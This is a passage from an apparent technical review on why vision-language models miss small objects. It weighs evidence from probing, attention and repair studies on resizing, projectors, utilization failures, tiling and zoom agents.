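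On 100 COCO images, the entropy was 4.84 before the projector, equivalent to about 126 effective dimensions. It fell to 2.48 (about 12 dimensions) after a trained linear projector and 2.04 (about 8) after a two-layer MLP. After a C-Abstractor, a projector built from convolutions, it was 3.59. Linear and MLP projectors with random weights left the entropy at 4.82, so training must have caused the drop. Jiang and colleagues interpret this drop as the removal of redundant detail.

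However, entropy measures spread, and it can fall without the vectors losing any information. Suppose the vectors have two independent coordinates with mean zero and equal variance, so that H = log 2 = 0.69. Multiplying one coordinate by ten lowers H to 0.06, but dividing that coordinate by ten restores the original vectors. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so adding the same large vector to every token lowers the entropy while preserving every difference between tokens.

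The study's controls confirm that this entropy does not measure information about the image. A random C-Abstractor raised it from 4.84 to 7.49, although no projector can add such information. The researchers also trained a projector with an extra loss that pulls the tokens for each object toward the vectors for its name. This lowered the entropy further, yet the model did 16% better at locating objects from descriptions. Low entropy can therefore accompany better use of small regions, though it may still mean that some differences between tokens have become too faint for the language model to use.

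### Queries that look at the same places

Projectors with learned queries carry a more specific risk because a limited number of queries must cover the whole image. In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined what the queries of a Q-Former respond to. They trained versions of one model that differed only in the projector, then traced each generated description back to the image using two maps. The first estimates how much each visual token contributed to the words, and the second estimates how much each image patch contributed to each visual token. Multiplying the maps gives an estimate of how much each patch contributed to the words. The estimates combine attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly those weights affect the output.

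The Q-Former had 64 queries for 576 patches, and many of the queries duplicated each other. In a photograph of several remote controls, two queries responded to almost the same panel in the bottom right. No query clearly picked out the purple and red buttons that distinguished the remote in the description, and the map from words to patches highlighted the wrong places. The map highlighted the right remote with an uncompressed projector, and also when the researchers averaged neighbouring patch features down to 64 tokens instead of using queries.

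The researchers then compared the designs at 144 tokens. In RefCOCO, the model must draw a box around an object that a phrase describes. POPE tests object presence, and TextVQA tests reading.

| Projector | Visual tokens | RefCOCO | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 576 | 46.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 |
| Averaging | 144 | 43.4 | 85.9 | 56.2 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 15.1 | 79.0 | 50.7 |

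The number of tokens can't explain the Q-Former's low scores, because averaging did much better with the same number. The loss was greatest for location, which fits the Q-Former's design, since its tokens don't correspond to fixed areas of the image. However, the Q-Former scored slightly higher than the other two on VizWiz.

The maps are weaker evidence than the scores because they come from selected images and only estimate influence. A patch with little influence may still have left a trace in a token. Yao and colleagues note that a Q-Former needs a lot of training data. Theirs had about 1.2 million examples, and they expect the choice of projector to matter much less when data is abundant. They add that averaging would also erase fine detail within each block if the compression were strong. The experiment shows only that queries can miss objects after modest training.

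### A deeper projector

If a projector is the bottleneck, a more powerful one should help without changing the encoder. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, tested this after finding that some of their models were strangely bad at locating objects. They had connected various frozen encoders to the same language model and trained the projector and language model. ViTDet, a vision transformer adapted to object detection, scored 66.0 on RefCOCO in its base size but 24.6 in its large size. VMamba, which scans the image in four directions instead of using attention, scored 69.5 in its small size but below 30 in both its tiny and base sizes.

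They replaced the usual two-layer MLP projector with a three-layer one and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. For VMamba, they also tried square images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of the original 1,333 × 800. The table gives RefCOCO scores.

| Encoder | Two layers | Three layers | Two layers, square image | Three layers, square image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTDet large | 24.6 | 65.7 | – | – |
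| ViTDet huge | 56.4 | 69.4 | – | – |
| VMamba tiny | 29.1 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| VMamba base | 28.4 | 31.5 | 62.8 | 64.6 |

For ViTDet large, adding one more layer to the projector raised the score by 41 points. The encoder was frozen and the images were the same, so the patch features must already have contained the locations. For VMamba base, the extra layer raised the score by only 3 points, while switching to square images raised it by 34. The square images have a quarter as many pixels, so erased detail can't explain the original failure.

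Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla interpret the ViTDet result as a transmission bottleneck, in which the two-layer projector did not pass on the locations. They suspect that VMamba base instead had a utilization bottleneck, in which the language model could not use locations from a wide image. The second interpretation is less certain, because changing the image's shape changes the encoder's output as well as the language model's input.

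Even the ViTDet result doesn't prove that the two-layer projector erased anything. The language model trained together with the projector, so the third layer may have put the locations into a form that was easier to learn from. The failure may also be partly due to chance, since the researchers used a single random seed and a two-layer projector was enough for the base-sized ViTDet. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show whether the failure is stable. If it is, probing the visual tokens from both projectors for object position could show whether the two-layer version lost the locations or only made them harder to use.

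## Objects that are represented but not used

Information about the warning sign can survive resizing, the encoder and the projector, and the model can still answer that there is no sign. This is a utilization failure. Several research groups have concluded that most errors on visual questions arise this way. If they are right, better encoders and larger images would fix only a minority of wrong answers.

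### When an encoder's features beat the complete model

The simplest evidence comes from comparing a model's answers with its own encoder's features. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) does this for four encoders, each connected to the same language model, Vicuna. The encoders stayed frozen, so any drop in performance between their features and the model's answers must arise after the encoder.

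A person can solve all six tasks from the images alone. In three of them, one image has a marked point and a second image has four, labelled A to D, and the model must choose the match. The readout for these tasks compares the encoder's patch features at the marked points and picks the option most similar to the reference, which requires no training. For depth, the readout is a small network trained to predict distances from the encoder's features. The other two readouts compare whole images.

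| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 readout | Model with DINOv2 | CLIP readout | Model with CLIP | Model with CLIP, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of another object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Same point in other light or from another angle | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Part with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
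| Nearer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Matching art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd one out | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The readout outperforms the complete model in every row, and on most tasks the complete model does about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The third row is weaker evidence for CLIP, because CLIP's readout there is barely better than guessing, so the model may have had little information to use.

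Fu and colleagues tested whether the features degraded on their way through the model by applying the same readouts after the projector and after each layer of the language model. The readouts kept working at almost every depth, although DINOv2's signal for function and art style fell sharply in the last layer. They also tested whether the wording of the question was at fault by putting 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors in front of the prompt and fitting them on 1,000 examples of the task, which helped only slightly. When they fine-tuned one component at a time, fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to use the visual features it receives.

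According to the paper, the developers of these models had trained only the projector, so it is not surprising that training the language model helped. But the conclusion also rests on Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, which did worse than readouts of their own encoders even though their developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

### Counting the utilization failures

Veikherman and colleagues estimate the share of errors that are utilization failures by looking at individual errors. A gap in average accuracy doesn't give this share, because the readout and the model may fail on different images. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, with the possible answers listed in the question. The 6,074 photographs come from a collection that averages more than 17 annotated objects per image.

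For each error, their probe runs two checks, and both must be positive. The attribute check uses the rank-based score described earlier to measure whether the right word outranks its competitors at the visual tokens inside a box around the object. The object check tests whether the model has located the object. The version that worked best measures the attention from the object's name in the question to the visual tokens inside and outside the box.

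On held-out cases, the combined probe scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Let H_i be 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let M_i be 1 if the probe finds both kinds of evidence for the right answer. The estimated share of utilization failures is

μ̂ = Σ_i H_i M_i / Σ_i H_i.

This gives 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen.

To allow for the probe's mistakes, the researchers also derive bounds on the true share μ. They run the probe on two altered versions of each photograph. One adds noise to the object, and the other blurs everything around it. With M₋ for the probe's output on the noisy version and M₊ for its output on the blurred-background version, the bounds are

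1 − P(M = 0 | error) / P(M₋ = 0 | error) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1 | error) / P(M₊ = 1 | error).

They hold assuming the probe is negative at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it is on the noisy objects, and positive at least as often when the evidence is truly present as it is with the background blurred.

Let q be the share of errors for which the probe finds nothing after the noise. Errors with missing evidence make up 1 − μ of all errors, and by assumption the probe is negative for at least a share q of them. Negative results therefore make up at least (1 − μ)q of all errors, so P(M = 0 | error) ≥ (1 − μ)q. Rearranging this gives the lower bound on μ.

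For LLaVA, the probe was negative on 100 − 84.4 = 15.6% of errors. The paper's lower bound of 77.5% implies that q was about 69%, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%, which implies a q of about 77%. The upper bound is less informative. Blurring the background raised LLaVA's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the upper bound near 97%. (The paper uses 86.5% for unaltered photographs in this comparison, slightly above its main estimate.)

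### How firm is the lower bound?

The lower bound depends on how much noise the researchers add. With no noise, q would equal 15.6% and the bound would be zero. With 90% noise, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, which would put the bound at about 83%. The researchers used 30%, at which people can still identify the object. This choice is cautious if the noise resembles a natural loss of evidence, because some evidence presumably survives 30% noise.

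But noise may be a poor substitute for natural loss. Random coloured pixels can push the probe away from the right colour. If an encoder misses a small red cup on a red tablecloth, however, the tokens inside the box still push the probe towards "red" because of the cloth, and this is mistaken for evidence of the cup's colour.

LLaVA's lower bound in effect assumes that, among errors where the evidence is absent, the probe reports it in at most 31%. If the true rate is b, the smallest share of utilization failures compatible with the results is (0.844 − b)/(1 − b), which falls to one half only when b reaches 69%. For Qwen, with 0.70 in place of 0.844, it falls to one half when b reaches 40%. The claim that most errors on these questions are utilization failures is therefore fairly secure for LLaVA and less secure for Qwen.

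Some of the errors may not be failures of either kind. To reduce the number of possible answers, the researchers merged the collection's labels, so that "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" became "triangular", "beige" became "white" and "off white" became "gray". A model that calls an octagonal sign round is marked wrong, though "round" is at least as reasonable as the official answer, "triangular". LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, and the estimates don't separate errors caused by disputable labels from real mistakes.

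The probe also found that in Qwen, evidence about material was strong in early layers, while evidence about colour and the object rose sharply near the end. The answer position has few layers left to collect a fact that becomes readable so late. Alternatively, the fact may be present earlier in a form that the output layer can't read.

### Charts, directions, counts and matches

Other groups have found the same pattern with different kinds of images. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, gave three open models scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions. All three models counted a single shape correctly every time and never counted 16 correctly. The researchers trained a linear probe for each kind of shape, such as the red square, to predict its coordinates from the encoder's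 vectors, and tested the probes on positions left out of the training. The probes could recover the right coordinates even when the model's answer was wrong. Giving a model the right coordinates as text improved its answers about one or a few shapes.

The paper also reports a 100% success rate, but for activation patching rather than for the probes. At the encoder's first layer, swapping the vectors at the shapes' positions between two plots always changed the answer as expected. According to a footnote, swapping vectors before any attention step is equivalent to swapping the image itself. At deeper layers, the same swap worked less well because attention had spread the information to other patches.

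*Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses images without recognisable objects, showing only a set of blue points and a set of red points that differ by a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. The models must say, for instance, which way the red points have to move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models scored between 47% and 52% on average. Probes on the encoders identified the direction with 83 to 85% accuracy. Probes on the last layer, at the position from which the model produces its answer, could still tell left from right with 80 to 86% accuracy. The models scored about 40 percentage points higher when they received the coordinates as text, which shows that they could do the geometry.

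The average for the encoders combines tasks with different results. Linear probes identify shifts and changes of scale with 97 to 100% accuracy, but rotations with only 57 to 78%. The encoders may lack some of the evidence for rotation, or linear probes may be too weak to extract it.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four models images of up to nine objects on a white background. They trained some probes to predict the true count and others to predict the model's answer, all from the vector at the last text position. Most types of probe scored above 80 on a scale that combines precision and recall, and close to 100 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did.

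The two sets of probes also relied on largely different directions in the vectors, which the researchers interpret as a misalignment between what the model encodes and what it outputs. The difference is stronger evidence of misalignment for linear probes than for multilayer ones, since a multilayer probe can end up with different weights in each training run. The objects in each synthetic set had a fixed size, so the total amount of colour in the image grew with the count. A probe could therefore estimate the count from the colour even if the vectors did not represent each object separately.

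Zhaoning Zhang studied matching across two images and found that evidence of a match can stop at different points in the model. When the images contained exact copies of a shape, the evidence reached the answer position but did not affect the answer. When the model had to match the same part in photographs of different animals or vehicles, the answer position contained no more evidence of the match than the output did. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 43.8% of these questions correctly, and a probe at the answer position scored 43.3%. A readout of the visual tokens at the marked parts scored 16 points higher than this probe. The gap was 26 points for InternVL3.5-8B and 14 for Gemma 3 12B.

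A researcher who probed only the answer position would classify the errors on photographs as representation failures, while one who probed the visual tokens would classify many of them as utilization failures. Both would be right about the vectors they examined, but the visual tokens are more relevant to deciding whether to replace the encoder.

### The objects in these tests

These studies agree across many models and tasks, but they mostly test things that an encoder can represent easily. The scatter plots and counting images have plain backgrounds. In *Sophon*, every point in a set moves together, so the answer doesn't depend on any single point. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) finds that a linear probe can read the slant of a textured surface from the average of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 64 visual tokens. Averaging works there because the texture covers the whole image, but it would almost erase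 an object that affects only one token.

The choice of questions also affects how many errors are utilization failures. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that depend only on the image, and earlier work had shown that large vision encoders do well on many of them, so a model that fails these tasks has probably failed to use its encoder. The MMVP benchmark is biased toward encoder failures because it uses image pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them. Neither set of questions can be used to estimate what share of errors in ordinary use are utilization failures.

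The photographs that Veikherman and colleagues used are closer to ordinary use, with many objects in natural scenes. But the questions cover only colours, materials and simple shapes that people had annotated. Annotators are less likely to record the colour of an object that is hard to notice, and colour is among the easiest things for an encoder to preserve. The researchers found shape hardest to read from the tokens, and they suggest this is because a small patch can reveal an object's colour or material, while its shape depends on the whole outline.

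### Was the probe told where to look?

Some of the readouts received the object's location, which the model has to find. The point-matching readouts that Fu and colleagues used take their features from exactly the marked positions, while the model must first find the markers, read their letters and keep track of which feature belongs to which letter. A model that compared features perfectly but failed to locate the markers would show the same gap. This would still be a utilization failure, since the evidence was available, but the model would have failed at the search rather than the comparison.

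In Zhaoning Zhang's test with copied shapes, this advantage accounted for more than half of the gap between the model and the readout that received the locations.

A readout can also rely on the drawn markers instead of the rest of the image. When Zhang replaced everything except the markers with grey, the readout lost only 6 to 16 points in five of six comparisons. In the point-matching test with InternVL3.5-8B, it scored 78.0% on the markers alone and 80.4% on the full images. It must have used the markers' positions or similarities between markers, so Zhang measured the gaps on photographs without markers.

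Veikherman and colleagues gave their probe the box around the object. This can inflate the estimate in crowded scenes, where the model may represent the right colour in the right place but be unable to tell which of 17 objects the question refers to. The box can also lower the estimate, because in the chart experiment, information about an object spread beyond its own patches in deeper encoder layers, and a probe restricted to the box can't read that part.

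The case for utilization failures does not depend on giving probes an object's location. The probes for chart coordinates, left and right, and counts did not receive it, and neither did the probe at the answer position that beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 23 points on copied shapes. These results are good evidence that models often fail to use information that a simple probe can find unaided, but they don't establish that such failures explain 84% of errors.

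### What attention to a region shows

Another version of the argument relies on attention. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues used photographs in which people had marked the region containing the answer, and compared how much attention the language model gave to visual tokens inside and outside it. Early layers attended mainly to the text. Deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

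High attention to a region doesn't show that the model recognised what was there. The attention weight a_ij depends on the query and the key, but the information passed to the next layer comes from the value v_j. If the question mentions a sign, the sign's token may get a high weight because its key encodes "a board on a post". But if the encoder lost the direction of the arrow on the sign, attending to that token won't recover it.

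A wrong answer with high attention to the right place can therefore come from either kind of failure. In one of the paper's error cases, the model connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver". Liu and colleagues suggest that the two often occur together in text and that the image didn't override this association. This is plausible, but the attention map can't distinguish it from a case where the model read the brand name and the remaining print was too small to read. Their maps also contained isolated high-attention patches unrelated to the evidence, which they had to filter out before using the maps to highlight images.

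*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws a similar inference about counting. When asked about a photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92, even though the encoder's attention formed three distinct clusters. The paper takes the clusters as proof that the encoder identified three regions correctly. But three bright uniforms could also produce three clusters, even if the vectors did not represent three separate people. A probe for the number of players, trained on other photographs, would be a better test.

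Low attention to an object is also poor evidence that the model ignored it. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that models store global information about the image in the vectors for the question's words. The model can use information about the object from those vectors even if the answer position gives almost no attention to the object's own tokens.

The same problem affects half of Veikherman and colleagues' probe, because its object check measures attention. For LLaVA, this check separated the inside of the box from the outside almost perfectly, with a score of 1.00, while a check based on word ranks scored 0.90. Attention is thus a very good sign that the model has located the object, but it doesn't show much about whether the tokens identify it. Most of the evidence for the 84.4% therefore comes from the attribute check, which measures the content of the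 tokens.

### From 7B models to current ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 to 2025. Outsiders can't probe the leading commercial models, so the evidence about them is indirect.

*Sophon* gives the clearest comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.2%, while the open models of about 7 billion parameters scored close to chance. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-VL scored 51.1% at 7B and only 54.7% at 32B, although Gazak and colleagues ran the larger version in a compressed form that may have reduced its accuracy. Grok-4.20, also a commercial model, scored only 49.8% and tended to give the same answer whatever the image showed.

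Zhaoning Zhang tested the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, which have the same type of encoder. On copied shapes, the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers was smaller in the 32B version, which matched familiar shapes almost perfectly. On photographs, the gap was about the same in both versions.

If training and scale mainly remove utilization failures, representation failures will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. For example, a model might have 84 utilization failures and 16 representation failures in every 100 errors. If a better language model corrected three quarters of the utilization failures and none of the representation failures, the share of representation failures would rise from 16% to 43% (16 of 37). Commercial models may also have better encoders, which would lower that share. The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% should therefore not be applied to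 current commercial models, though both kinds of failure probably still occur in them.

### Small and rare objects

None of these studies splits its estimate by object size or rarity, so they can't establish whether utilization failures also dominate for small or rare objects. The overall share of utilization failures can be high even if most errors on small objects are representation failures. Suppose 90% of a model's errors concern large objects and 10% concern small ones, and utilization failures account for 90% of the errors on large objects and 34% of those on small ones. The overall share is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 34% = 84.4%, which equals the estimate for LLaVA.

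*Grid2Matrix* comes closest to separating utilization failures from missing evidence by object size. Its probes identified nearly every coloured cell when each cell filled a patch, but missed many when four cells shared one. Qwen3-VL-8B already failed on much larger cells, where its errors were probably utilization failures. With the smallest cells, missing evidence could also have caused errors.

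The closest evidence on rare objects comes from *VLMs Need Words*, which compares shapes that have familiar names with shapes that have none. It reports that models do much better on the named shapes, although probes find enough information in the vectors for both kinds. This suggests that models fail to use the information about unfamiliar shapes at least as often as they do for familiar ones. But the task is to find an exact copy of a clearly drawn outline, so the encoder needs no special feature for the shape. Recognizing a night snake is harder because the encoder must have learned what distinguishes it from similar snakes.

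Researchers could measure the effect of object size with the photographs that Veikherman and colleagues used, since every object in them has an annotated region. They would group the errors by the number of visual tokens that the region covers and compute the estimate and both bounds for each group. They would have to repeat the noise test for each group, because a small region may contain only one or two tokens that mix the object with its background, and the probe is more likely to mistake the background's colour for the object's. To study rarity, they would also need to count how often each object occurs in the encoder's training data, which is possible only when that data is public.

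## What a repair reveals about where the fault lay

Probing an object's visual tokens requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. They can still change the input, such as by cropping the photograph, and check whether the answer improves. Researchers with an open model can also retrain or replace one of its components. Even when a change fixes the answer, the changed part may not have been at fault.

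That conclusion doesn't follow, because a change in one place can compensate for a fault in another. If someone mishears a quiet speaker, a microphone solves the problem, and so does a hearing aid. For two possible faults A and B, the odds after a successful repair are

P(A | fixed) / P(B | fixed) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(fixed | A) / P(fixed | B)].

Suppose an error is equally likely to have been caused by A or B, and cropping fixes 90% of the errors caused by A and 80% of those caused by B. If cropping fixes the error, the probability that A was the cause rises only from 50% to 53%. If cropping fixed only 10% of the errors caused by B, that probability would rise to 90%.

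A failed repair can also mislead, because a second fault can hide the benefit of fixing the first. In the point-matching test by Fu and colleagues, DINOv2's features were far better than CLIP's, but switching to DINOv2 did not help the complete model, which failed to use either encoder's features.

### One car in a parking lot

Vohra and Xu give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 × 6,000 pixel drone photo. Suppose the car is red and Claude answers that it is grey.

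The easiest test is to compute S, the car's width in visual tokens. Claude's service shrinks the photo to 2,212 × 1,659 pixels, which leaves the car about 5.5 pixels wide, or 0.2 of a 28-pixel token. A value this low makes resizing a likely cause, but that also depends on what the question asks about. Each pixel the model receives is the average of about 13 original ones, so a plain red roof stays red, but a roof rack one pixel wide fades into the roof.

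The next test is to cut a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel region around the car from the original file and ask again. Claude receives this crop at full size, so the car is 20 pixels wide and S is 0.71. If Claude now answers "red", at least four changes could explain it: the crop restored the original pixels, spread the car over more of a token, removed 98% of the scene, and narrowed down where Claude had to look.

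A second crop distinguishes the first explanation from the others. The user shrinks the photo to 2,212 × 1,659 pixels, cuts out the same region, now about 277 pixels wide, and enlarges it to 1,000 × 1,000. This version has the same scene, number of tokens and S as the original crop, but lacks the detail lost in resizing. If Claude succeeds with the original crop and fails with this one, resizing erased something it needed. If it succeeds with both, the shrunken photo contained enough information and the fault arose later.

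To test the effect of the surroundings, the user covers everything except the car and a strip of tarmac with plain grey and sends the photo at its original size, so the car again arrives 5.5 pixels wide. A correct answer means that those few pixels were enough, and that the other cars and the search for the right one caused the error. It doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model failed, because the encoder's attention mixes information between patches, and the mask changes that information.

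The last two tests require an open model, so they can't show what went wrong inside Claude. A researcher can give such a model the same shrunken photos and train a probe on its patch features to tell red cars from grey ones. The researcher can also increase the language model's attention to the tokens covering the car. The table shows what to expect if each fault occurred alone.

| Only fault | Crop from the original | Crop from the shrunken photo, enlarged | Surroundings covered | Probe on patch features | More attention to the car |
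|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing erased the colour | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Fails | Wrong |
| The encoder loses objects this far below token size | Right | Right | Wrong | Fails | Wrong |
| The language model can't find the car among the others | Right | Right | Right | Succeeds | Right |
| The language model finds the car but assumes that cars are grey | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Succeeds | Uncertain |

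The ordinary crop works under three of the four faults, so it is useful as a repair, but its success doesn't show which fault caused the error. Comparing the two crops identifies cases where detail was erased, and covering the surroundings separates problems of size from problems of search. Real errors will fit the table less neatly, since several faults can occur together and a model may guess the right colour.

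### Tiles and zooms on real photographs

Vohra and Xu tested two practical versions of the crop on their 601 questions about small details. With tiles, the model receives an overview of the photo followed by a 2 × 2 grid of overlapping pieces cut from the original, or a 3 × 3 grid if the photo is at least 4,000 pixels wide. With a two-step zoom, the model first gives the coordinates of the region it needs, then receives that region alongside the overview. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

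| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini, and the zoom did about as well with roughly 40% of the image tokens. The larger gains for the OpenAI models come mostly from photos that the service had rejected when they were sent whole.

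Tiles did more than undo the resize, since they also helped with photos that Claude received at full size. On those 304 photos, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photos that the service had shrunk, they added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. Restored detail therefore probably explains much of Sonnet's gain on the shrunken photos, but less of Haiku's. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different photos and questions.

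A single corrected answer is weaker evidence than these averages. Each model answered between 8 and 37 questions correctly with the whole photo but incorrectly with tiles. Vohra and Xu asked each question once per setting, so some of the corrections must also be luck. Someone diagnosing the red car should ask the question several times with each version of the image.

### Search load

Shi and colleagues offer an explanation for gains that restored detail can't account for. They define search load, L, as how much the model must search through and report in one call. This load includes the targets, the look-alikes and the rest of the scene, and it can be high even when every object is large enough to see.

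They tested this with synthetic images in which the number of targets changed while the canvas, the number of tokens and S stayed fixed. Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. Truncated answers don't explain the drop, since 335 of the 336 calls in the experiment ended normally. Newer models did much better with 96 targets. Recall rose from 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 1.00 for Sonnet 5.5.

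Part of this load is unavoidable for any model. If n targets lie at random positions in an area A, and a reported point counts as a hit within a distance τ, locating all of them takes about

n log₂(A / (nπτ²))

bits. On a canvas of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with 42-pixel targets, τ is 21 pixels, so two targets take about 17 bits and 96 take about 286. Qwen3-VL found about 21 of the 96, so it reported far more positions than in the easy case and still missed most of them.

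Search load also depends on the scene. GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47 when Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of an architectural drawing into one image instead of showing them separately, keeping S the same. The packed images contained a median of only four targets, so the extra lines and look-alikes must have caused most of the drop.

Splitting an image at its existing scale reverses this experiment. On natural images with many similar objects, sending four same-scale tiles in separate calls raised the F1 score for small objects by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. S did not change, so magnification can't explain the gain. Search load is therefore a plausible reason why tiles help Claude on full-size photos.

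The explanation fits the 601 questions less closely, though. Vohra and Xu sent all the tiles together, so each image contained less of the scene, but the whole call, including the overview, contained slightly more. The encoder had less to process per image, while the language model still had to search everything. Each detail also appeared at least twice, which gave the model another chance to find it. Asking about each tile in a separate call would help distinguish these effects.

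### When splitting does harm

Some ways of splitting an image make the objects smaller. A common method rescales the image until its symbols reach a set size, such as 44 pixels, and then cuts it into tiles. On a small drawing whose symbols were already larger than the set size, this reduced S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Where symbols were already large, the method lowered recall in 19 of 21 model-dataset combinations.

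Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image into tiles can't lower expected recall if no tile shrinks the objects and neighbouring tiles overlap by the width of one object. The proof assumes that the model does no worse with more tokens per object or less surrounding content. In a controlled test of eight models, no result significantly violated this assumption, but OpenAI models violated it on images larger than the researchers' standard input.

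The rule for splitting drawings raises S to at least 1.5 and never lowers it. On 34 architectural drawings, splitting raised recall from 0.62 to 0.90 for Gemini 3.8 and from 0.37 to 0.56 for Qwen3-VL. GPT-6.1 already found 97% of the symbols in whole drawings, and found nearly all of them after the split. Splitting therefore helps little when a model needs fewer tokens per object.

The rule is expensive for very small objects. Showing the whole parking lot with a 20-pixel car at S = 1.5 takes at least

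8,000 × 6,000 × 1.5² / 20² = 270,000

tokens, compared with fewer than 4,800 for the whole photo. Covering the lot at the original scale costs far less. It is cheaper still to enlarge only the region that matters, but then something has to find that region first.

### Zoom agents

A zoom agent is a model that can request crops while answering. On large drawings, GPT-5.6 scored an F1 of 0.97 as a zoom agent and 0.91 with fixed tiles. It zoomed an average of 11.4 times per drawing, and on several sheets it began by requesting a regular grid of crops, which amounts to tiling. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.95 as a zoom agent and 0.90 with fixed tiles, a difference that could be due to chance.

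Shi and colleagues then changed one feature of the agents at a time. Reducing the search load alone brought no significant gain, while enlarging the objects raised GPT-5.6's F1 by 0.11. Claude's F1 rose by 0.09 when the crops came from the original file instead of from enlarged pixels of the shrunken image. As with the two crops of the parking lot, this comparison suggests that Claude had been missing detail that the resize erased.

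The agents built on Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL scored only 0.64 and 0.21 over all the drawings. They counted the symbols as accurately as with tiles but often placed them wrongly, because the agent itself has to convert a position in a crop into a position on the full drawing, whereas ordinary software does this for tiles. The repair had introduced a new error, which a researcher who saw only the low scores might mistake for a failure of zooming to reveal the symbols.

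### Removing the background

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HiDe*, argue that zooming helps mainly because it removes the background. They tested the open models Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on V\*Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photos. Enlarging whole photos did not consistently improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it on questions about two objects. For Qwen2.5-VL, they also kept the resolution fixed and gradually covered everything outside the marked objects, and accuracy rose steadily as they covered more. Trimming away the blank areas raised it further, while adding blank space lowered it.

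This is good evidence that the models often had enough pixels to answer and that the surroundings interfered. The evidence that object size doesn't matter is weaker. Enlarging a whole photo adds tokens for the background as well as for each object, and the test with blank space shows that extra tokens do harm, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The targets may also have been large enough already, since Vohra and Xu put their median shorter side at 36 pixels, or 1.3 tokens for a model with 28-pixel tokens.

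Covering the background also removes the need to search, because only the objects in question stay visible. To separate distraction from search, a researcher could leave the background visible and mark the objects with a thin outline. If the outline helped as much as the cover, the model's main difficulty would be finding the objects.

Veikherman and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they blurred everything around the object in each photograph, with LLaVA's error rate falling only from 39.2% to 36.6%. Blurring leaves rough shapes and colours in place, and their photos were not chosen for tiny targets, so the model probably had less to search. How much the background matters seems to depend on the images as well as the model. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the relative importance of object size and surroundings differs from model to model.

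Liu and colleagues propose a repair that needs no marked objects. It uses the model's attention to locate the things named in the question, then assembles those regions into a compact image that keeps their relative positions. The model receives this image along with the original. InternVL3-8B's score on V\*Bench rose from 80.6% to 91.6%. An earlier method that crops a single region improved answers about single objects but lowered the score on spatial questions from 78.9% to 75.0%. A crop that cuts off one of two objects removes evidence, so a wrong answer after cropping can't show that the original pixels were sufficient.

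### Directing attention inside the model

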